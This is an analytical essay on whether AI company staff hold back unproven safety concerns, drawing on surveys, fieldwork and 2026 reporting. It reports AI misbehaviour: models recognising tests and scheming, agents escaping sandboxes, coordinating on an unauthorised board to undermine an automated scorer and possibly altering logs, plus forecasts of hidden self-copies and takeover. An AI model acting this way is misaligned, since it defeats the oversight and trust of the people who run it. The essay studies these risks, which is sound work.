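Companies rarely test a model in the situation where the harm would happen, often because doing so would be dangerous, so they measure something related instead. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself cannot establish how it will behave in a product, where it works with instructions, tools and other software. In one comparison, the same surrounding software raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum but left another's unchanged.

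Chan similarly said that the safety tests companies publish before a release may not represent how people have actually used the models. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, OpenAI also acknowledged that existing biology benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Its replacement has 100 routine tasks and should be a closer match, but it still tests how well agents interpret data rather than whether they can do the experiment.

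Careful tests also take time, so they often cover older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) examined studies of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median gap was three months. An employee worried about this month's model may therefore have only weak evidence about it, because the stronger evidence covers a model that few people still use.

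### The model may recognise the test

The researcher at the launch meeting faces this problem. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The score for a record *t* is the share of the *K* questions to which the model gave the answer "test":

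*P*(*t*) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) / *K*,

where each *v* is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". Li and colleagues then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The figure rose from 0.76 to 0.89 across three Anthropic models and from 0.78 to 0.83 across three OpenAI models. Small gaps between models mean little, because about 11 percent of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written them.

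Li and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of a later model. Apollo Research also found that, after training aimed only at making it more capable, OpenAI's o3 had begun to reason about how it was being scored. Companies may therefore produce this ability unintentionally.

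A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. Li and colleagues did not study behaviour. They asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The evidence on behaviour conflicts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests.

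However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently in it, though it examined this in depth in just one model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models mentioned being tested extremely rarely in its evaluations, but allowed that they may sometimes notice a test without mentioning it.

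The researcher's worry is therefore plausible, but she can't assume that it applies to her model. The problem has stopped at least one alignment assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

If she counts bad behaviour in a test as confirmation and good behaviour as a sign that the model recognised the test, no result can count against her worry. To avoid this, she needs to name a result that would change her mind. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. One possibility is that her own model would still behave well after such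 an adjustment, which would give her reason to worry less. The method is less certain to work on a habit that nobody deliberately trained, and it requires access to the model's internals, which she may have but an outsider usually would not.

### Someone else has the evidence

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

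According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was using an unauthorised message board. The team also noticed forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. An engineer on another team who suspected in June that agents were escaping their test environments might have had no evidence, even though colleagues had records that supported her suspicion.

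A concern like hers can be checked directly, so it is not strictly a speculative risk, though it can look like one to the person raising it. The difference matters to the company, which could answer her by asking another team, without waiting for a better test.

Outsiders have even less evidence than employees. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that they could not rule out that agents had successfully altered their own logs after those dates.

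According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data, and permission to run the models and reproduce the behaviour. Many employees would not have all of that either. There can be good reasons to limit access, since transcripts of a break-in could help someone else repeat it, but an employee may then lack evidence more because of her permissions than because the risk is small.

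### A theoretical worry that came true

OpenAI's framework for judging dangerous capabilities mostly dates from 2023, when, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, many of the concerns in it were "theoretical scenarios rather than present realities". By September 2026, Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. An employee who raised this danger in 2023 could have explained how it might happen but could not have cited a case. After July 2026, she could cite OpenAI's own report of an incident, which the company calls a "warning shot".

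The incident does not confirm every fear about agents that escape. OpenAI was running the models with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. Cotra found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking information about the automated scorer so that they could undermine it, which is different from seeking lasting power over people. Although she was an expert who already knew about the incident, she had expected a few separate escapes. The evidence instead showed about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, 700 of which worked together on the attack.

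Nobody can demonstrate Cotra's next forecast either. She wrote in August 2026 that agents would probably be able, within six months, to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company, and that this could plausibly lead to a takeover. People will be able to judge the first claim in 2027, although a company that finds no hidden copy won't know whether agents were unable to make one, didn't try, or hid it well. The second claim depends on the first and on many later events.

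Evidence can also become harder to get. Many checks rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this reasoning to become harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though not by design. An engineer who could have checked a concern by reading an older model's reasoning may therefore be unable to check it in that model's successor.

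### A worry with weak support

Many biosecurity experts have worried that AI could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this concern between June and August 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the leading language models and the internet, and 76 to the internet alone.

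Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps.

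Before the results, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would finish. They greatly underestimated how hard the work was, but they may have been right about the relative effect, because their predictions imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

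The trial weakens the claim that mid-2025 models made a large difference to novices, but Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It may understate the danger from people who are better at using AI. It may also overstate what a novice could do outside a laboratory, because participants did not have to find the materials or set up the equipment.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts in November 2026. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle for novices. They also found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. This reopens the question without answering it, since good advice may still not be enough for someone who has never kept cells alive. An employee who cited the trial to dismiss the concern in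 late 2026 would be relying on evidence about models more than a year old. The improved advice, however, is only indirect evidence that models can help novices in the lab.

### What missing evidence says about a concern

How much a lack of evidence counts against a concern depends on how likely someone was to find evidence if the concern was right. Suppose that a person thinks there is a probability *p* that a concern is correct, and that a test would detect the problem with probability *d* if it existed. Assume for simplicity that the test never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the concern is correct becomes

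*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If a problem initially has a 20 percent probability of existing, finding nothing in a test with a 90 percent chance of catching it lowers that probability to about 2 percent. Finding nothing in a test with a 36 percent chance of catching it, like the biology trial's chance of detecting doubled odds, lowers the probability only to about 14 percent. If nobody can run a test, or if the model would always behave well in one, the chance of catching the problem is zero and the probability stays at 20 percent.

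So "nobody has shown this" can be a strong objection when people have looked in a way that would probably have found the problem. It is a weak one when the model needed to test the concern does not exist, and it may be no objection at all when the speaker lacks permission to see the records. But none of these obstacles makes a concern more likely to be right. The formula also doesn't give the starting probability, which has to come from the quality of the mechanism and from how similar worries have turned out. Two colleagues might reasonably start at 2 percent and 40 percent, and after the same inconclusive test they would still disagree, at about 1 percent and 30 percent.

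## Do AI company staff withhold concerns because they lack data?

Many people who work on AI say they have kept quiet about a safety concern at least once. The reasons they give mostly concern their careers and money. They rarely mention a lack of data, though hardly anyone has asked them about it directly. Some staff at frontier AI companies also publicly warn of catastrophes that nobody can demonstrate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people believe they need data before raising a concern.

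### How many stay quiet

The highest figure comes from Movchan Agency's 2026 survey of AI workers. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82 percent of them had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting, meaning the company shares that staff earn by staying for a set time. If these are percentages of the people who had stayed quiet, at least 18 percent gave neither reason.

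If Mousicos's wording follows the questionnaire, the question already included a reason for staying quiet. Someone who had kept quiet because they lacked data could not have answered it accurately. They might have said yes, because looking foolish is also a professional risk, or no, because they weren't worried about their job.

The survey also covers very different concerns. An accuracy concern might be that a sales demonstration makes the product look better than it is, and nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. "AI workers" is also a broad group, and many of them may never have worked at a frontier AI company. Movchan Agency published the result on its own blog and benefits commercially from a high number.

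The 82 percent figure is not unusual. Interviews by Milliken and colleagues gave 85 percent for people in ordinary jobs. Questions about whether something has ever happened tend to produce high figures, and they don't show how many concerns a person raises for each one withheld, or whether AI staff speak up less than people in other jobs.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections, may provide better survey evidence. It invited staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a survey on what stops people speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. The answers on evaluation could show whether managers ask for data. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey, and AIWI promised a report, but it does not appear to have published any results by late November 2026.

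The survey will have its own weaknesses because only volunteers answer, every question is optional, and respondents need not name their employer. In its invitation, AIWI says it plans to screen out impostors with trivia that only insiders would know and by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, but it also promises to collect no metadata. People too frightened to speak up at work might notice this contradiction and not respond. But people with a grievance have more reason than most to take part, so it is hard to guess which way the results will be biased.

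Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes AIWI as saying that an AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

### Fieldwork inside technology companies

Academic fieldwork on AI staff is older and concerns everyday products more than catastrophe, but it comes closer to identifying causes. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethical considerations into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies that prioritised product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. The workers also found ethics hard to quantify in companies that set goals and rewards by metrics.

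The difficulty with metrics is the closest thing to the data rule in research on AI staff, but it is a feature of the company, not a belief the worker holds. A newcomer with no implicit theories would face it the first time she raised a concern. If managers do decide by numbers, staff who withhold a worry because they have no numbers are judging their employer correctly, and encouraging them to speak would mainly disappoint them. Some of the worries in this research could be at least partly counted, so a harm that nobody can yet test would presumably fare worse in the same companies.

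The workers in the study were employed to raise ethical issues, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary engineers keep quiet. Ali and colleagues concluded that people took great personal risks when they raised such issues, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. That finding supports fear as a reason for withholding concerns at least as much as it supports a lack of data.

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied the "license to critique", the extent to which team members feel allowed to criticise. They had three corporate teams and one activist team, whose members had already worked together, play a game designed to start a wide discussion of AI ethics. The researchers then asked the players to compare that discussion with their team's earlier ones.

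Power relations in the group affected whether people were willing to criticise, and so did their ideas about the scope of the discussion. People can easily mistake a problem of scope for a lack of evidence. If the head of the project thinks a launch meeting is for checking that the tests are finished, a remark about whether the tests measure the right thing is out of place however well the speaker can support it. The researcher with a handful of odd transcripts might blame her lack of data, even though data would not have helped.

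Widder and colleagues also found that the game's hypothetical setting was unlikely to change any real product, but more likely to help people find colleagues who shared their criticisms. Martin similarly found in interviews that hospital staff talked more easily over coffee than through official channels. Four teams are too few to show how common any of this is.

### What staff have told outsiders

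In early 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security, commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone's staff had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). One employee thought their company had too few safeguards to keep control of an artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that could do most tasks as well as a human). Another complained that safety was lax because of a reluctance to slow down.

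Escape was a speculative risk in 2024, and the employee told strangers about the worry without proof. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that many of those who confided in his team were weighing whether to go public, and expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. This motive differs from the fears in Movchan Agency's survey. A person who thinks this way believes that her company listens to her and wants to keep it that way.

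Harris and his co-authors chose which worries to publish and used them to argue for government action. Also, his remark about influence concerned public whistleblowing, so it can't show what the same people told their managers.

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its framework for judging dangerous capabilities, criticised the company in an essay for The Atlantic after he left. According to People Matters, the essay criticises a culture of speed. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and that AI companies need the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear power plants or busy airports. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

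Robinson's complaint, in this account, is not about demands for data, but it bears on evidence indirectly through what the industry calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear. The method is sensible when early problems are small and reversible, and it gives engineers real observations in place of guesses. But a problem then gets most attention after it has happened, which leaves little room for concerns about something that must not happen even once.

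The most recent testimony comes from Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, in which more than two dozen sources described arguments already going on inside the companies. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the disputes were over whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to keep training new ones at all. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

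Mills's article is better evidence of unresolved disagreement than of silence, because concerns that people argue about across a company are not being withheld. Her sources did not let her print their names, though, which suggests that they saw some danger in being identified. Their employers did not dismiss the concerns. According to International Business Times UK, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

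### What each explanation predicts

The reasons people give for their own silence may be incomplete, so it helps to ask what we would expect to see if each explanation were true. Besides the belief that one needs data before speaking up, the main possible explanations are fear of harming one's career or losing equity, contracts that forbid disclosure, a belief that speaking up is futile, honest disagreement about the danger, and scientific training that discourages unproved claims.

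| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What staff have done |
|---|---|---|
| The data rule | People raise documented worries and hold back unproved ones until evidence arrives | Warnings multiplied after the July 2026 incident, but some staff had given unproved warnings years earlier |
| Fear for career or equity | People hold back documented worries too, and speak more freely when anonymous | Many speak anonymously and cite this fear, but some sign their names |
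| Contracts | People keep quiet towards outsiders, even after they leave, but not towards managers | Staff complained in 2024 that agreements stopped them warning the public |
| Futility | People speak, see no change, then give up or leave | Some have left, while others still press executives |
| Honest disagreement | Quiet staff report little worry even in confidence | Surveys of AI researchers find wide disagreement |
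| Scientific training | People avoid unproved claims of every kind, hopeful ones included, even among friends | Staff share their worries freely in private chats |

The strongest evidence that money keeps staff quiet is the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. AIWI puts the equity at 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Because Kokotajlo spoke, his case shows what speaking could have cost him, but not how many others signed and kept quiet. A promise not to disparage covers well-documented criticism as much as speculation, so data would not have protected him.

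Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to either and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, but her former colleagues may still take the episode as a warning, much like the rumours Morrison and Milliken describe that link dissent to a missed promotion. Her objections concerned a kind of harm people already know how to recognise, so anyone who took that warning would become more cautious about raising any concern, proved or unproved.

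Contracts are a separate matter from equity, although Kokotajlo faced both. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that their confidentiality agreements were so broad that they could not speak about their worries. Such agreements limit what staff may tell the public, a regulator or a journalist. They don't forbid an engineer to tell her manager that a model worries her, so they can't explain why she says nothing in a meeting. At most they may weaken her position, since a manager has less reason to address an objection that can't be made public.

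Futility was the most common reason for silence among the Irish doctors. Several things about AI staff fit this explanation, including the resignations. But people who had given up would not petition their bosses, and many staff evidently do. A New York Times report that The Irish Times republished in September 2026 drew on a dozen employees of four AI companies. Six of them said staff were urging top executives to pause development. Two said colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed, which might mean they are persisting or starting to give up.

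### People with nothing to withhold

An employee who thinks the danger is small has no concern to withhold, and AI experts disagree widely about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found more opposition among AI safety specialists to the field's standard views than expected, and noted that many ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

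Different survey questions can give opposite impressions of how concerned AI researchers are about existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns that nearly 4,000 researchers described in their own words. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, with similar shares in industry and academia. Malicious use by criminals and others came up most often, at 10.6 percent. Yet in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

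Both results can be true of the same person. She might give extinction a 5 percent chance when asked for a number, but mention deepfakes when asked what worries her. A launch meeting is more like the second case, because nobody there asks for probabilities. If a small worry never comes to mind in the meeting, she has not knowingly withheld it.

People inside the frontier companies also disagree about AI risk. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, another account of the Axios interviews, reports that some experts are convinced that people can keep control of AI even if its abilities grow sharply, while others want to pause the training of new models. Counting all quiet staff as withholding concerns would therefore include some optimists.

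Some of the disagreement about speculative risks is over evidence. An engineer with a strong preference for measurement may hear a careful argument that a future model could deceive its makers, find no fault in it, and still not believe it until someone shows her an example. She then has no concern to raise, so a survey about silence would rightly leave her out, even though her demand for data has the same practical result as keeping quiet.

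Scientific training might produce this attitude even in staff who are not afraid to speak. But if it explained most of the silence, staff would be equally reluctant to share unproven good news, which is common at AI companies. Executives justify their investments with forecasts of medical breakthroughs and faster scientific progress, which The New Voice of Ukraine points out remain forecasts. Executives and researchers make claims for different purposes, so an executive's speech does not show what a careful researcher would put in a paper. Still, a company that tolerates bold guesses about benefits does not seem to object to guessing in general.

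Private conversations also give some reason to doubt this explanation. The Irish Times quotes messages from a group chat among Anthropic employees that described a colleague's public warning as "what we've all been saying". If staff were holding back because they lacked data, they should hesitate in the chat too, at least to some extent. Staff who speak more freely there than elsewhere seem to be thinking about who is listening.

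### Fear and missing data together

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long been very scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". He has an interest in saying that many insiders secretly agree with him. But his remark suggests that lack of data and fear for one's reputation, usually treated as competing explanations, may be linked. An alarmist raises more alarm than the evidence supports, so people may fear for their reputations because they lack data.

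Detert and Edmondson's own description of the data rule has fear in it, since the believer expects that a speaker without evidence or answers will look bad. A survey that records only the feared outcome will then miss the part that data played. This can be written as a pair of simple equations. Let *N* be 1 if a concern lacks data and 0 if it has them, *C* the cost that the person expects from raising it, and *W* the probability of withholding it:

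*C* = *c*₀ + *aN*

*W* = *w*₀ + *b*₁*N* + *b*₂*C*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of missing data of *b*₁ + *ab*₂. Suppose missing data raise the harm staff expect from speaking up by 2 points on a seven-point scale, each point raises the chance of withholding by 10 percentage points, and missing data have no other effect (*b*₁ = 0). A concern without data is then 20 percentage points more likely to be withheld than one with data, yet everyone who kept quiet could truthfully say that they feared for their career.

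Movchan Agency's figures fit this, but they fit equally well if *a* is zero and staff fear for their careers whatever evidence they have. To tell the difference, a researcher could ask staff at a frontier AI company to recall one concern they raised and one they withheld, and to rate how much evidence they had for each and what they expected to happen. If the withheld concerns had weaker evidence, and staff expected worse consequences from raising them, the data rule would have some support even though nobody named it. The answers would still rely on memory, and people tend to remember having had good reasons for what they did.

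Missing data can change what people say without silencing them, as an example from outside the AI companies shows. LeadDev quotes a technology worker named Kapoor, who criticises AI by talking about concrete difficulties such as cost and maintenance. He avoids sweeping or emotional claims because others might take them as opposition to innovation. This is a good way to get a hearing, but if staff at a frontier AI company did the same, their managers would hear a good deal about whatever can be measured and might conclude that nobody had larger worries.

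### Staff who warn without proof

Since the summer of 2026, many staff have broken the implicit rule against raising concerns without data. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power, a prediction no one can test yet.

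People who kept their jobs said similar things. The Irish Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 percent. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. In the same month, The New Voice of Ukraine reports, OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned that models were getting better at telling when someone is watching them. His warning resembles the worry that the researcher at the launch meeting kept to herself. Fortune reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, some of them senior, had signed a letter in July.

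These warnings are the best evidence against the idea that the data rule generally silences AI staff. People who had an estimate and an argument but no demonstration predicted human extinction under their own names, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public. The warnings also count against the fear explanation, though a senior researcher with many other job offers has less to fear than most.

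Researchers may have spoken up because their evidence had improved, but the 2024 letter and the confidences given to Gladstone came long before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disclosed that incident in July, and Coxon said that such incidents had raised his concern. Roy Bahat, an investor, told the New York Times that "sober researchers" who had prided themselves on being even-handed now sounded terrified. If new evidence is why these researchers spoke up, they had been following something like the data rule.

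The order of events in September also suggests that permission mattered. Coxon posted on a Tuesday, Hubinger the same day and Kirsch that Friday, and The Irish Times describes other staff as taking their cue from Coxon. Nobody learned much about the dangers of AI in those few days, but a colleague had now spoken first and a great many people had listened, so speaking looked less eccentric. This evidence covers only a few days and a few people, some of whom may have been willing to say the same thing all along if a reporter had asked.

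Staff's own organising points to the same conclusion. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced that week, aims to strengthen safeguards and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Acting together protects people from retaliation and makes them harder to ignore, but it doesn't help someone who can't prove her point. However, many safety researchers already work on building better tests and may not need a coalition for that.

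The visible warnings can't show how many people still say nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the companies whose staff signed the July letter had 20,000 employees between them, so that the signatories made up 6.5 percent. The rest would include, in unknown proportions, people who disagree, never saw the letter, dislike letters or were afraid to sign.

Most of the public warnings also concern the industry, the pace of progress or the human race, rather than a flaw in a particular colleague's work. Someone can believe firmly that AI may end civilisation, say so online, and still hesitate to tell a colleague that his evaluation is flawed. Nobody expects figures to support the warning about civilisation, but people will respond to the criticism by asking for the transcripts, how many there were and what else might explain them. The data rule could therefore operate in meetings without visibly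 affecting public debate. This possibility fits the evidence, but no study of AI staff has tested it.

### Which speculation a company accepts

Companies may also differ in which unproved worries they are used to hearing. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress days after Coxon's resignation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". An employee at either company who says that advanced AI is dangerous is partly repeating the chief executive's view. Burris would class this as nearer to supportive than to challenging voice, and his experiments suggest that managers would not hold it against the employee. Asking to stop a training run is challenging voice, even though the reasoning may be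 the same.

If so, the bar for evidence depends less on how speculative a claim is than on whether the company already shares it. The best-known dispute over such a bar took place at Google in 2020, over very different worries. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had written a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from bodies of text too large to document, and misled readers into thinking the models understood language. Google told Gebru and her co-authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names.

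Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He said it fell short of the company's publication bar because it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and reducing bias. By his account, Gebru then set conditions for staying, and Google accepted her resignation when it could not meet them.

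Gebru said Google had fired her. She had asked who had objected and why, and had proposed discussing a leaving date if the company refused. Her employment ended at once, and Google cited an email in which she had complained to colleagues about its treatment of her and its record on diversity. Members of her team said the company did not normally enforce the two-week rule. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for confidential material but never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her.

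Dean's standard has some merit. A paper that lists the dangers of a technology and leaves out the remedies can mislead its readers, and academic referees often make that objection. A company may also reasonably care about what appears under its name. But a paper about dangers doesn't have to be a balanced survey, and Google could have let the authors publish and then responded to them. The conference they had submitted the paper to accepted it, and it appeared in March 2021.

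Gebru did not keep quiet, so the dispute is not an example of an implicit voice theory. Google's stated objection was that she had left out some data, not that she had none. Reviewers could make that objection to almost any critical paper about a fast-moving subject, and the main question is whether Google applied it evenly. To show that it did, Google would need examples of favourable papers that reviewers sent back for leaving out harms. In December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had asked researchers in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

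Colleagues who watched the affair could have concluded that criticism needs more thorough support than praise does, which is a version of the data rule, or that criticism is dangerous however thorough it is. A junior researcher who then decided against writing her own critical paper might not have known which of these conclusions had stopped her.

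## How much evidence should a concern need before it is raised?

A concern should need very little evidence if raising it commits others to only a few minutes of listening. Defenders of a high evidentiary bar for AI risks mostly want it for laws and other major decisions, and some of their leading opponents accept that a ban needs stronger evidence than an inquiry. Both sides write mainly about governments, so their arguments don't transfer directly to an employee in a meeting. The hardest decisions are in between, such as whether a concern that nobody can test deserves a week of two colleagues' time.

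### Why someone might want a high bar

False alarms take up attention that real dangers need. Suppose a safety team can review 20 concerns a year and staff send it 400. If the team can't tell which are stronger, it has to choose roughly at random, and a genuine danger has a 5 percent chance of being reviewed. If staff had to check their concerns first, they might send only 40, and a genuine danger that was still submitted would have a 50 percent chance. A speculative risk might well not be submitted. But defenders of a high bar are right that accepting every concern also hides dangers.

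Some worries are also hard to rank. A manager can compare a fault that affects one record in fifty with a fault that affects one in a thousand, but she can't easily compare either with a suspicion that a model is hiding something, especially if the person who suspects it can't name a result that would change his mind. She may then rank the worries by how frightening they sound or who raised them.

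In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against putting numbers on such worries. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. Car insurers can count past cases, but there are no past cases of anything similar to extinction from AI. Astronomers have a reliable model for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or whether people will lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of AI extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest only on the forecaster's own judgement.

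In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, but a quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more and a quarter at 0.25 percent or less. Among people with a strong record of forecasting other events, the median was 0.38 percent, and the lowest quarter were close to zero. The top quarter of AI experts and the bottom quarter of forecasters therefore differed by a factor of at least 100, and few people changed their minds.

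A track record can't settle who is right about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never reports less than a floor of ε = 1 percent, so she exaggerates every rarer danger, sometimes enormously. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even there the effect on their scores is tiny. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, where the number needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, and about a trillion under another, where it grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. An employer who wants to know which of his staff exaggerate rare dangers has the same problem and far fewer forecasts.

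Shared alarm can also come from groupthink. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often go into AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. In AI safety circles, they argue, giving a high estimate of the probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. New forecasters may also start from earlier published estimates, so the range of estimates can narrow even though nobody has learned anything new.

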